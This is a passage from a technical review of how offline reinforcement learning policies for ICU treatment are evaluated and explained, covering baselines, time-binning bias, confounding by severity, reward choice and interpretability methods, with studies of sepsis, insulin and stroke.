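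*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared a policy that imitated doctors with policies learned by CQL and BCQ. All three gave more vasopressor when blood pressure was low, as a doctor would expect. But the WIS and FQE estimates varied substantially and their confidence intervals overlapped, so the evaluation could not establish which policy was best.

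### Comparing learned policies with simple baselines

A policy's estimated value is easier to interpret alongside estimates for policies that should do badly, such as random ones. In *Position* (2024), Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance varied considerably with the evaluation method and the definition of the treatment problem. With some evaluation methods and rewards, random policies scored better than learned ones.

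Random treatment of septic shock is very unlikely to be better than a sensible policy, so a result that favors random treatment usually means that something is wrong with the evaluation or the reward. If researchers had tested only the learned policy against the clinicians, they might never have noticed the problem. A policy that never gives treatment is another useful baseline, as the misleading result in Gottesman and colleagues' study shows.

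Another check is to compare a learned policy with behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the treatment a doctor would give, without using patient outcomes. If the learned policy does no better, the comparison gives no evidence that learning from outcomes improved it. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) reports that its policy, a decision tree that clinicians can read, did better than standard behaviour cloning and about as well as deep reinforcement learning.

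A related baseline, often called a propensity policy, chooses each treatment at random, with the same probability that doctors would give it to similar patients. Its estimated value should be close to the doctors' observed results. If it is much higher or lower, the researchers have probably misestimated the probabilities or the values, and should fix the problem before they compare any new policies.

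Pei and colleagues' results include something close to this test. They trained a second neural network to imitate the clinicians, with the same design as their model of the clinicians' policy but a different random start and somewhat more concentrated choices. FQE produced similar values for the two, 0.583 for the imitation and 0.567 for the clinicians. The doubly robust estimates were far apart, at −0.481 for the imitation, with an effective sample size of 2.5, and 0.667 for the clinicians. Small differences between the two models' probabilities had multiplied over the stay, which makes it hard to trust doubly robust estimates for policies that depart further from usual care.

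The Beijing evaluation had much less extreme weights because Pei and colleagues mixed each policy with the clinicians' policy. They also reduced the choice to five levels of vasopressor. Random treatment, once mixed this way, had the same doubly robust value as the clinicians' policy, 0.330. R-LLMC scored 0.387, but the interval for its advantage over the clinicians ran from −0.043 to 0.172. An evaluation that cannot distinguish partly random treatment from the clinicians' decisions is unlikely to detect a modest improvement over those decisions.

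## Data and modelling errors that the checks can miss

Every check described so far compares a model with patient records, so it depends on how researchers prepared those records. Before training, they group measurements into time steps, decide which variables describe a patient and define a reward. They usually prepare the training and test records the same way, so a policy that has learned from a mistake in the preparation can score well on test records that contain the same mistake.

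### Time windows that misplace the treatment

Sepsis studies usually reduce each four-hour window to one value per measurement, often the average, and one dose per drug. This discards the order of events within the window. Suppose that a patient's mean arterial pressure averages 75 mmHg from 4:00 to 8:00, and that the next window goes as follows:

| Time | Pressure (mmHg) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 76 | |
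| 9:00 | 72 | |
| 10:00 | 50 | Doctor starts a vasopressor at 10:10 |
| 11:00 | 62 | Pressure is recovering |

The average for this window is 65, and the average from 12:00 to 16:00 is 74. The doctor responded to a pressure of 50, and the pressure then rose. A program that receives only the averages can pair them with the drug in two ways:

| Source of the state | State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
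| Same window as the drug | 65 | Vasopressor | 74 |
| Window before the drug | 75 | Vasopressor | 65 |

With same-window pairing, the patient's state includes the 11:00 reading, taken when the drug was already working. Researchers call this look-ahead bias because the state includes events from after the decision. A hospital could not reproduce that state when the doctor had to act, because the average is available only at 12:00, nearly two hours later.

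Taking the patient's state from the previous time window keeps out readings made after the treatment decision, but it can also make a cause look like an effect. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal in one window and falls by 10 mmHg in the next, and a doctor responds to the fall with a vasopressor. The data will show the drug being given at normal pressure and the pressure falling afterwards, so the low pressure that prompted the drug looks like its result.

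Shengpu Tang of Emory University and colleagues examined same-window pairing in a paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to the university, they found it in 80% of the papers they investigated on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including their own earlier work. In simulations based on clinical data, policies trained with this pairing recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. These policies left mortality unchanged, while policies trained on correctly aligned data reduced it by 8–10%.

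Tang and colleagues think developers carried the method over from models that only predict events. A model that predicts sepsis can summarise a window at its end, but a treatment policy must select an action at the start. They propose shifting the action index back by one step, which gives the previous-window pairing in the table.

FQE and other retrospective checks miss the error if the test records have the same misalignment. In the example, FQE would estimate the outcomes that follow a vasopressor at an average pressure of 65, and the outcomes of held-out patients would match that estimate, although no doctor made a decision based on that average. Developers can find the error by using the original timestamps to check that every measurement in a state was taken before the treatment paired with it.

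### Reversed cause and effect in insulin records

The shift recommended by Tang and colleagues removes look-ahead bias, but it can still reverse cause and effect, as the blood pressure example shows. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured how often this happens in the MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive care patients who received continuous insulin infusions. They took each state from the window before the action.

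Researchers looked for glucose readings that had probably prompted a change in treatment. In 39,342 cases, a reading above 10 mmol/L preceded an increase in the insulin rate, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In another 2,049 cases, a reading below 3.9 mmol/L came before insulin was reduced or stopped, with a median delay of 8 minutes. If the reading and the response fell in the same time window, the processed data represented the reading as a result of the response.

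Grouping the records into time windows, known as binning, reversed more than 70% of these pairs, and wider windows reversed more. The share is so high because the delays are short. If two events are 14 minutes apart and the first happens at a random moment, the chance that both fall in the same window is about 77% for a one-hour window and about 94% for a four-hour window. Shortening the window to an hour therefore leaves most of the problem.

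Averaging also hid dangerous readings. For example, glucose readings of 3.0, 5.5 and 9.5 mmol/L average 6.0, within the target range, although the first reading is too low. Binning merged separate changes in the insulin rate into a single action, so a policy could not learn from the effect of each change.

### A simulated trial of insulin policies

Frost and colleagues then tested whether these distortions harm the policies that algorithms learn. They used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. Their 30 virtual patients were adults, adolescents and children in equal numbers. They used 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test, and proceeded as follows:

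1. They trained a program directly in the simulator and chose a version with about 70–80% of its best performance. This program played the part of a competent but imperfect doctor.
2. The simulated doctor set insulin rates at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours, which produced 10 million recorded steps.
3. They prepared four versions of the records. One kept the original decision times, one treated every ten minutes as a new decision, and the others used two-hour and four-hour windows.
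4. They trained three algorithms on each version, with 50 runs for each combination. The algorithms were behaviour cloning, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), another method that limits reliance on unrecorded actions.
5. They let the finished policies treat the test patients in the simulator, for up to 48 hours at a time, and compared the results with FQE's predictions.

CQL and IQL did best with the original decision times and clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated doctor, and their performance was up to 60% lower than with the original times. Two-hour windows reduced performance less, but no policy trained on them beat the simulated doctor.

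The ten-minute version kept the order of events, but only IQL improved on the simulated doctor with it, and only modestly. This version turned a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions, so the policies learned to choose doses as if they could correct them frequently. When they could not, a poor dose could continue for much longer than it would have in training. The policies also did worse than expected when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that each extra decision gave the policies another chance to make an error and reach unfamiliar conditions.

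FQE did not detect the damage from binning. Its predictions for CQL and IQL were fairly accurate with the original and ten-minute records. With binned records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, although these policies at best matched the simulated doctor. The algorithms had searched the distorted records for actions that looked beneficial, and FQE had learned the value of those actions from the same records. A developer who saw only the FQE results could have proposed a clinical trial of a policy that was worse than existing care.

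Running the policies in a simulator with irregular decision times exposed the error. Without a suitable simulator, developers can at least count the reversed pairs in their own data and repeat the evaluation on records that keep the original times. Frost and colleagues recommend training on such records too, with a Bellman target that allows for the time between decisions:

r + γ^Δt V(s′)

Here Δt is the number of basic time steps until the next decision, and r is the discounted sum of the rewards earned in between. With ten-minute steps and γ = 0.99, the discount is 0.99⁶, or 0.94, for a decision that lasts one hour and 0.89 for one that lasts two.

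The trial is strong evidence that binning can make FQE's estimates wrong, because the simulator supplied the true results. The effect may be larger or smaller in hospitals. The simulated patients had few measurements, so losing detail may have mattered more than it would with forty variables. The decision times were random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues also did not test methods that estimate transition probabilities, such as the AI Clinician's. Still, 43 of 50 healthcare studies they reviewed used records binned into regular intervals.

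### Choosing the length of a time step

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Yingchuan Sun and Shengpu Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They used 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, of which 5.9% ended in death, and paired each state with the treatment given in the following window. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting in the evaluation, so a policy's value is its estimated survival rate as a percentage.

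Policies with different step lengths are hard to compare because they make different numbers of decisions. Sun and Tang therefore evaluated each policy on test records prepared with every step length, and converted the doses where the lengths differed. These are the results on one-hour test records for policies trained with BCQ and a nearest-neighbour model of doctors' choices:

| Step length in training | WIS value (95% interval) | Effective sample size | FQE value |
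|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.4 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 96.9 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.1 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 93.4 |

The clinicians' value was 94.1. The four-hour policy had the highest WIS value but the smallest effective sample, and its FQE value was level with the clinicians'. Sun and Tang concluded that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results across all their tests. This advantage is tentative because the intervals overlap heavily. Sun and Tang also chose the minimum effective sample sizes by hand and excluded stays shorter than eight hours.

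Longer time steps make an evaluation look more reliable than it is. When Sun and Tang tested each policy on records with its own step length, the effective sample size rose from 48 patients with one-hour steps to 162 with four-hour steps and 306 with eight-hour steps. Longer steps mean fewer decisions per stay, so more patients keep a substantial weight. But they also discard more of what happened between decisions, and the effective sample size does not measure that loss.

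Coarse test records can also hide differences between policies. FQE gave all four policies a value of 95.3 on four-hour records, but their values ranged from 93.4 to 96.9 on one-hour records. Developers should therefore test a policy on finer records than those used to train it, and check whether its value and recommended doses change.

### Treatments missing from the records

A database may also omit a treatment altogether. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* points out that the program then records less treatment than the patient received, which distorts the value of every action involved.

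Suppose 160 patients receive a vasopressor and 32 die (20%), while 20 of 40 similar patients who don't receive it die (50%). If the database loses the infusion records of 40 treated patients, of whom 8 died, it will list 80 patients as untreated, with 28 deaths (35%). The drug will then appear to reduce mortality by 15 percentage points instead of 30.

Testing on held-out patients cannot reveal this error because their records come from the same database. Developers could look for it by checking a sample of stays against pharmacy records or infusion pump logs.

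### Policies that undertreat the sickest patients

Accurate and complete timing would not prevent confounding by severity, which arises because sicker patients get more treatment and also die more often. If the recorded state does not fully capture how ill patients are, a helpful treatment can appear to kill them. Suppose that these 200 patients all have the same recorded state:

| Patients | High dose | Low dose |
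|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 40 of 80 died (50%) | 12 of 20 died (60%) |
| Less ill | 2 of 20 died (10%) | 12 of 80 died (15%) |
| All | 42 of 100 died (42%) | 24 of 100 died (24%) |

The high dose reduces mortality in both groups, but it appears to increase mortality overall because doctors gave it mainly to the sicker patients. A program given only the totals will recommend the low dose for everyone. Survival would then fall from 67% under the doctors to 62.5%, because 60% of the sicker patients and 15% of the others would die, but FQE would predict a rise to 76%.

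As with the hidden selection in the invented hospital, importance sampling would give the same wrong estimate, and a calibration test would find no error.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* names the clinician's overall impression of a patient as one influence that the records may leave out. For example, a doctor may increase the dose because a patient looks worse than the measurements suggest.

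Real policies show the pattern that such confounding would produce. Lu and colleagues compared deep Q-network policies for sepsis with doctors' decisions at different levels of organ failure. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. Doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the maximum doses of both fluids and vasopressors, but the policies rarely did. Lu and colleagues suspected that the models had not properly accounted for severity or doctors' reasons for treating.

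*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* also found that its policy departed from doctors' treatment at high SOFA scores, but attributed this to a shortage of data. Collecting more records of very sick patients would help if the cause is a shortage, but it would not remove the confounding if the new records were missing the same information.

A policy's average value can hide undertreatment of a small group. Comparing the recommended doses with doctors' doses in each severity band reveals it. The comparison cannot establish whether the policy or the doctors are right, but if a policy withholds vasopressors from most patients in severe shock, its developers need a clinical reason beyond a favourable value estimate.

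### Testing how the dose responds to worsening illness

Ren and Liao (2026) proposed a more direct test, the counterfactual clinical audit, in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, presented at the annual symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association. An auditor changes a patient's physiological measurements and uses the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines to judge whether the recommended treatment responds sensibly. For instance, the auditor could raise a patient's lactate from 2 to 4 and then to 8 mmol/L, leave everything else unchanged and record the recommended vasopressor dose at each level.

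An audit of two systems trained on MIMIC-III found that the Medical Decision Transformer reduced the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, contrary to resuscitation guidelines. The other system, HCT-RL, responded consistently. It combines CQL with restrictions on the actions it can choose and weights based on the probability of each treatment.

Ren and Liao use the term "toxic mimicry" for policies that copy harmful patterns from the records. For example, when a dying patient with very high lactate moves to comfort care, doctors may stop vasopressors because the goal has changed from survival to relief of suffering. If the records do not mark that change, a program may learn that very high lactate calls for a lower vasopressor dose.

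FQE estimates the returns of a policy that may differ from the doctors' own, so Ren and Liao's claim that it assesses only imitation of doctors' behaviour is too strong. But FQE summarises the policy in one average and does not test how the dose changes with a particular measurement. If few patients have very high lactate, dangerous doses for those patients may hardly affect the average.

The audit is useful because it needs no estimate of what would have happened to the patient, but the changes need to be chosen carefully. Lactate, for example, seldom rises while every other measurement stays the same, so the altered patient may be unlike any real one, and a strange recommendation may then reflect extrapolation. A policy can also pass the audit if it moves the dose in the right direction but still recommends far too much or too little.

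### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

Severity can also distort an evaluation through the reward. Kihun Rhee of the medical AI company JLK investigated this in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study discussed in the previous section. The patients came from a Korean registry, and the policies chose among six drug options in the acute phase and at discharge. The options included two antiplatelet drugs together and an anticoagulant with a statin.

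The reward came mainly from patients' scores three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The policy learned with CQL beat the doctors by an estimated 0.0069 under FQE (p = 0.048). Rhee then added a penalty for marked neurological worsening within 72 hours. The estimated advantage rose to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002, which many readers would take as strong evidence of improvement.

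Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how ill patients were on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score from information that excluded treatment, then based the reward on the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

adjusted reward = −(actual score − predicted score) / 6

For example, a patient predicted to score 4 who ends at 3 gets a reward of +0.17, and a patient predicted to score 1 who ends at 2 gets −0.17. Under the original reward, these patients get −0.50 and −0.33, so the second ranks higher even though that patient recovered less well than predicted. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in a similar way.

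| Reward | Estimated advantage over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| Three-month outcome and penalty | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Adjusted three-month outcome | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| Adjusted three-month outcome, original penalty | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| Adjusted three-month outcome and penalty | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
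| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
| Adjusted one-year outcome | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

After Rhee adjusted the whole reward, the learned policy no longer had a clear advantage over the doctors at three months or one year. Adjusting the three-month outcome but not the penalty made the policy look worse than the doctors. The original advantage of 0.0101 was also small. It corresponds to about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, whereas the paper takes one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

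Rhee's explanation of the problem, reward-embedded confounding, is incomplete. Both policies start with the same patients, so if FQE were accurate and the policies stayed the same, subtracting each patient's predicted score should change both policies' values by the same amount and leave the advantage of one over the other unchanged.

The change therefore suggests that FQE made errors related to severity, or that CQL learned different policies from the different rewards. The prediction model may also have supplied information about severity that FQE lacked, because it used 743 baseline features, compared with 421 in the policy's state. The original reward also had terms for death and excellent recovery that the adjusted one left out. Whichever explanation is right, the estimated advantage was too fragile to support a change in treatment.

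The E-value, a common test for confounding, did not detect the false advantage. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The E-value for the reward with the original penalty was 18.37, which looks very reassuring, but the test concerns only factors missing from the records. Rhee attributes the false advantage to severity information that was in the records.

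The E-value is also questionable. Rhee had to convert the policy's advantage into a risk ratio, and used the exponential of the advantage divided by its standard error. With this formula, a more precise estimate gives a higher E-value even if the benefit is no larger. The figure of 18.37 therefore partly reflects the precision of the estimate, and does not reliably measure how much confounding the estimated benefit could withstand.

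Rhee also compared treatments directly in 32,583 patients, using weights and outcome models but no learned policy. None of the three comparisons showed a significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes, the kind caused by a blocked artery. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, the rate of recurrent stroke of any kind was about one percentage point higher in those who received anticoagulants. Rhee attributes this to confounding, since the patients given anticoagulants had more severe initial strokes and the comparison group had only 527 patients.

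That result suggests also checking whether a method recovers a treatment effect already known from trials. If an established treatment appears harmful, the method has probably not removed the confounding, and its estimates for new policies deserve little trust.

The stroke study does not rule out better drug choices. Adjusting the reward may have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's more cautious estimate. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation already received anticoagulants, which left little room for improvement. The patient's state also barely changed between the two decisions, so the data were poorly suited to learning a sequence of treatments.

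### Rewards that measure the wrong outcome

A policy may accurately maximise its reward even when the reward measures the wrong outcome. In the stroke study, the drugs were meant mainly to prevent another stroke, but the reward measured disability, much of which came from the first stroke. A policy could therefore get a higher reward without preventing any further strokes.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) compares the rewards used in sepsis research. A simple reward for survival or death is less likely to misrepresent the goal than one based on SOFA scores. However, the survival reward gives the algorithm much less information, so learning requires more data and off-policy estimates vary more.

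Some researchers instead reward a policy for lowering the predicted risk of death. The 2021 paper warns that this predicted risk depends on how clinicians usually treat patients. Suppose patients with a sudden drop in blood pressure usually survive because doctors respond at once. A risk model trained on their records will assign a fairly low risk to the drop. A learned policy will then lose little reward for letting the pressure fall, even if it does not give the treatment that kept those patients alive.

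*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* uses such a reward, based on changes in its mortality index. The paper's justification is that the index predicts death fairly well but, as noted earlier, such an index does not show which treatment works better.

FQE and calibration tests cannot detect a badly chosen reward, because they measure success with that same reward. Developers can check for this problem by estimating the policy's effect on outcomes outside the reward, such as survival, repeat strokes or treatment complications. If a policy increases the reward but improves none of these outcomes, the increase probably comes from a flaw in the reward.

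### Moving a policy to another place or time

A policy may also fail when it is used for patients or in practices that its training records did not include. Testing it on held-out patients from the same hospital cannot reveal this problem, because their records reflect the same equipment, recording habits and treatment customs. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that off-policy evaluations may not carry over to other settings or to later practice.

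Rhee found a large shift over time within the same stroke registry. Korean guidelines on antithrombotic drugs changed in 2018, and a CQL policy trained on earlier patients matched the treatment given to only 65.4% of later patients. The policy's original evaluation had compared it with a standard of care that no longer applied, though this does not mean that the policy would have harmed the patients whose treatment differed.

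Differences between hospitals can also mislead developers. Across the registry's 20 hospitals, the learned policy's estimated advantage tended to be larger where doctors agreed with it less (a correlation of −0.495), but the correlation was only −0.026 with the fully adjusted reward. A developer who saw only the first result might have concluded that the hospitals with the least agreement had the most to gain from the policy.

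Moving a sepsis policy from intensive care to an emergency department would be a big change. Emergency doctors often start treatment before laboratory results arrive, whereas many intensive care patients have already received fluids and had repeated blood tests. If the policy needs a recent lactate value and there isn't one, the software must fill it in, and the patient state given to the policy may not match the patient's actual condition. Before moving the policy, developers should count how many emergency patients had close matches in the training records, and how often doctors gave those matching patients the treatment that the policy recommends. They should then repeat the evaluation on recent emergency department records, using only the information that doctors had when they made each decision.

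## Methods for explaining a recommendation

A policy's average value is of little help to a doctor who has to accept or reject one recommendation for one patient. Developers therefore try to explain recommendations as well, partly to help clinicians decide and partly to find faults that an evaluation has missed. The methods explain quite different things:

| What it explains | Method | What goes in | What comes out |
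|---|---|---|---|
| The measurements behind a recommendation or value | Feature attribution | A trained model and patient states | A score for each measurement |
| The policy as a whole | Distillation | The policy's recommendations in many states | A small decision tree |
| The policy as a whole | Decision-point model | Patient records | Advice for a few kinds of patient |
| The records behind a value estimate | Influential transitions | An evaluation method and its data | A short list of records to review |
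| The predicted course of a stay | Trajectory inspection | A policy, a model of patients and medical notes | Simulated stays beside the real one |
| The predicted course of a stay | Formal verification | A policy, a model of patients and a precise question | A probability |

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes a model. An explanation can have high fidelity even if the model's values don't match what happens to patients.

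### Scoring the measurements

Feature attribution scores each measurement by its effect on the model's output. In permutation importance, the simplest version, a program shuffles one measurement among the patients, leaves the others unchanged and counts how many recommendations change. If shuffling lactate changes 30% of them and shuffling age changes 2%, the policy depends much more on lactate.

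Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide a single output among the measurements. Suppose a model's average value for giving a vasopressor is 0.70. The value is 0.60 with only a patient's low blood pressure as input, 0.50 with only the patient's high lactate, and 0.45 with both. Adding lactate first lowers the value by 0.20, and adding it after blood pressure lowers it by 0.15, so lactate's Shapley value is the average of these changes, −0.175. The same calculation gives −0.075 for blood pressure. Together they account for the whole drop from 0.70 to 0.45.

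With n measurements, the formula for measurement i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

C is a set of other measurements, |C| is the number of measurements in it, and v(C) is the model's output given only those measurements. The first bracket makes every order of adding the measurements count equally. With forty measurements there are about a trillion sets, so programs approximate the sum, most often with a method called SHAP.

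Developers often apply SHAP to both the learned policy and the clinicians' policy. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* does this for steroid doses, and *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* does it for a sedative. In the sedative study, both policies depended mainly on inspired oxygen, heart rate, temperature and platelet count. The next most important input was propofol, another sedative, for the clinicians' policy and bilirubin, a marker of liver function, for the learned policy. The liver clears dexmedetomidine, so a doctor might find the use of bilirubin reassuring, but the ranking doesn't establish that the policy uses bilirubin for that reason or that the resulting doses are better.

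The scores can be misleading. A trained policy needs a complete set of measurements, so a program has to fill in the ones it masks, or treats as unknown. *ReShap* (2026) warns that careless masking can create states unlike any in the training data, which makes the scores unreliable. Shuffling can also create such states, for example by giving a patient in deep shock someone else's normal blood pressure. The scores can also understate the importance of closely related measurements. If the state includes both systolic and mean blood pressure, shuffling either one may change little, because the policy can still use the other.

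The meaning of the scores also depends on which output they explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats behaviour, outcomes and value predictions as separate things to explain. For instance, if old age lowered the value of every treatment by 0.20, age would be prominent in an explanation of Q even though it had no effect on which treatment the policy chose. Explanation is also harder over time because a measurement can affect a patient's outcome through several later treatments. According to *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the usual fast approximations are designed mainly for single predictions and need adapting to sequences of decisions.

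Even a sound score describes one trained network, and another network trained in the same way may get different scores. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022) asked whether a published sepsis policy was safe for pregnant patients. If the policy relied heavily on measurements that pregnancy changes, such as the white blood cell count, its advice might not suit these patients. They trained the same model design ten times and each time used a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to rank the measurements by importance. The rankings varied so much that many measurements could have swapped places, and those with the highest average importance varied most. They concluded that feature importance was not useful for evaluation in this situation.

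Developers can easily test an explanation by retraining the network and checking whether the main reasons for the recommendation stay the same. If the reasons change each time, a doctor shouldn't take them as facts about the patient's illness.

### Fitting a small tree to the policy

Distillation replaces a network with a simpler model that imitates it. Developers record the network's recommendation in many patient states and fit a small decision tree to those recommendations. One branch might recommend a low dose of vasopressor if mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg and lactate is above 4 mmol/L. Fidelity is the share of states in which the tree and the network recommend the same treatment.

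*From Black Box to Bedside* (Lan, Yu and Charles, 2025) trained deep Q-networks on sepsis records from MIMIC-III and distilled them into shallow trees with a fidelity of at least 0.998. Agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 for the baseline network to 0.906 for the best one because behaviour cloning was added to the training; the trees did not contribute to the rise. A network trained to copy clinicians will agree with them more often, whether or not the clinicians were right.

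Lan and colleagues report that the imitation did not reduce the policy's value. But the policy agrees with doctors 90.6% of the time, so it can improve on their care only in the remaining decisions, about one in eleven. Neither figure measures whether the policy helps patients when it departs from doctors' choices.

Average fidelity can also hide errors where they matter most. A tree with a fidelity of 0.998 differs from the network in two decisions per thousand. If ten of those thousand decisions concern patients in severe shock and both errors fall among them, the tree's decision is different from the network's in a fifth of those cases. Developers should report fidelity separately for the sickest patients.

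Written explanations are harder to check than trees because a language model that receives the choice after the policy has made it can give a sound medical reason that played no part in the choice. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a rationale from the patient's state, the chosen action and retrieved background text. *Delphi* (Tao, Qin and colleagues) also aims to explain why a treatment suits a particular patient.

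### Models built around a few decisions

Developers can express the policy as rules that clinicians can read directly, which avoids the question of whether a second model describes it faithfully. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses decision trees to predict what clinicians do, including a separate tree for whether they will switch treatment, and derives candidate policies for sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis from those trees.

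Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, instead reduced the number of decisions the policy makes. They divided 15,653 intensive care stays with low blood pressure from MIMIC-III into one-hour steps and considered four treatments: none, fluids, vasopressors, or both. They then looked for decision regions, which are groups of similar patients whom doctors treated differently. Among 102,844 time points, they found 19 regions in which doctors had given each of at least two treatments to more than ten patients. The policy makes a recommendation only in those regions and follows usual practice everywhere else.

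With so few regions, an ordinary algorithm can find the best policy exactly, and a clinician can examine the whole policy on one page. The approach also helps with evaluation, because the policy never recommends a treatment that doctors rarely give to such patients. With a survival-based reward, the policy's effective sample size was therefore still 705, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Its weighted importance sampling value was −0.30, compared with −0.67 for current practice.

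Clinicians who inspected the regions found some of the advice sensible. In one region, patients had borderline low blood pressure but otherwise reassuring measurements, and two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment where doctors tended to give vasopressors. Other advice was doubtful. The policy recommended both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses of both and needed a lot of oxygen, although doctors may withhold fluids from such patients to keep fluid from collecting in their lungs.

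The two regions with the most severe low blood pressure are the most worrying. Two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment there, while doctors were divided. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been likely to die whatever anyone did, so the algorithm found little benefit in treating them. Confounding by severity would produce the same advice, and decision regions are exposed to it because doctors who treat similar-looking patients differently may be responding to something the records omit. The advantage of this design is that clinicians saw the advice. If the policy had been a network with forty inputs, they could have missed it because the average result looked good.

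Clinicians' comments led Zhang and colleagues to add variables and focus on patients with a mean pressure below 65 mmHg. The estimated gain over current practice then grew from 0.15 to 0.37. Such revisions can improve a policy, but if developers test every version on the same patients, part of the gain may come from fitting the policy to those patients.

### Finding the records behind an estimate

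A value estimate may depend heavily on a few records, and a clinician can judge whether those records are believable. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure this by removing one record at a time:

influence = | value without the record − value | / | value |

In the earlier five-patient example, one patient had a weight of 4 and the weighted estimate of survival was 0.83. Removing that patient lowers the estimate to 0.50, so the patient's influence is 40%. For FQE, the method removes single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Refitting the model thousands of times would take too long, so Gottesman and colleagues derived exact formulas for two kinds of FQE. One kind estimates a value by averaging over similar recorded transitions.

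They flag any transition whose influence exceeds a chosen threshold, 5% in their experiments. If no transition is flagged, the estimate is at least stable. Otherwise, clinicians review the flagged transitions. If one leads to a state where no similar patient received the recommended treatment, it is clear without expert opinion that the records cannot support an evaluation.

They tested these rules on simulated cancer patients, for whom they knew the true value of a policy that gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops:

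| Simulated records | Error in the value | What the method flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Under 1% | Nothing |
| Too few | 38% | A sequence with no similar records to continue it |
| Somewhat variable responses | 8% | Several typical responses |
| Extreme outliers | 23% | Patients with atypical responses |

The researchers then tested the method on real data from 346 stays of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, and an intensive care specialist reviewed the results. The method flagged six of 6,863 transitions as influential. In one, which had an influence of 29%, the patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged, yet nobody gave treatment, and the patient was alert with normal urine output. The specialist judged the reading to be a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another, a patient deteriorated suddenly but received fluids only in the next time step, which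 the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected these records, neither transition was still influential.

A single faulty reading could thus shift a policy's estimated value by more than a quarter, and no confidence interval would have identified it. However, the method finds only errors concentrated in a few records. If the same time-stamp fault affects thousands of steps, as happens when researchers group measurements into four-hour windows, each step has little influence and the method flags none of them. The percentage change is also hard to interpret when the estimated value is close to zero, as it can be on a scale from −1 to +1.

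Which patient stays most influence an estimate depends on the evaluation method as well as the data. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three kinds of importance sampling to the same simulated patients, each method had a different set of most influential stays. Clinicians' approval of the records behind an FQE estimate therefore does not cover the records behind an importance sampling estimate.

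### Comparing simulated stays with real ones

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) ask clinicians to examine whole stays. The method needs a model of how patients change, such as the transition probabilities in the AI Clinician. Starting from a real patient's state, a program applies the recommended treatment, draws the next state from the model and repeats this until the simulated stay ends. A clinician then compares several simulated stays with the real one, using the patient's medical notes.

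Nobody can review thousands of stays, so two rules select those most likely to reveal a fault. The first selects stays where the recommended treatment is surprisingly aggressive, meaning that doctors gave it in at most 1% of similar cases and that it goes well beyond their usual care. The second selects stays with surprisingly good predicted outcomes, where the simulated patient does much better than the real one did.

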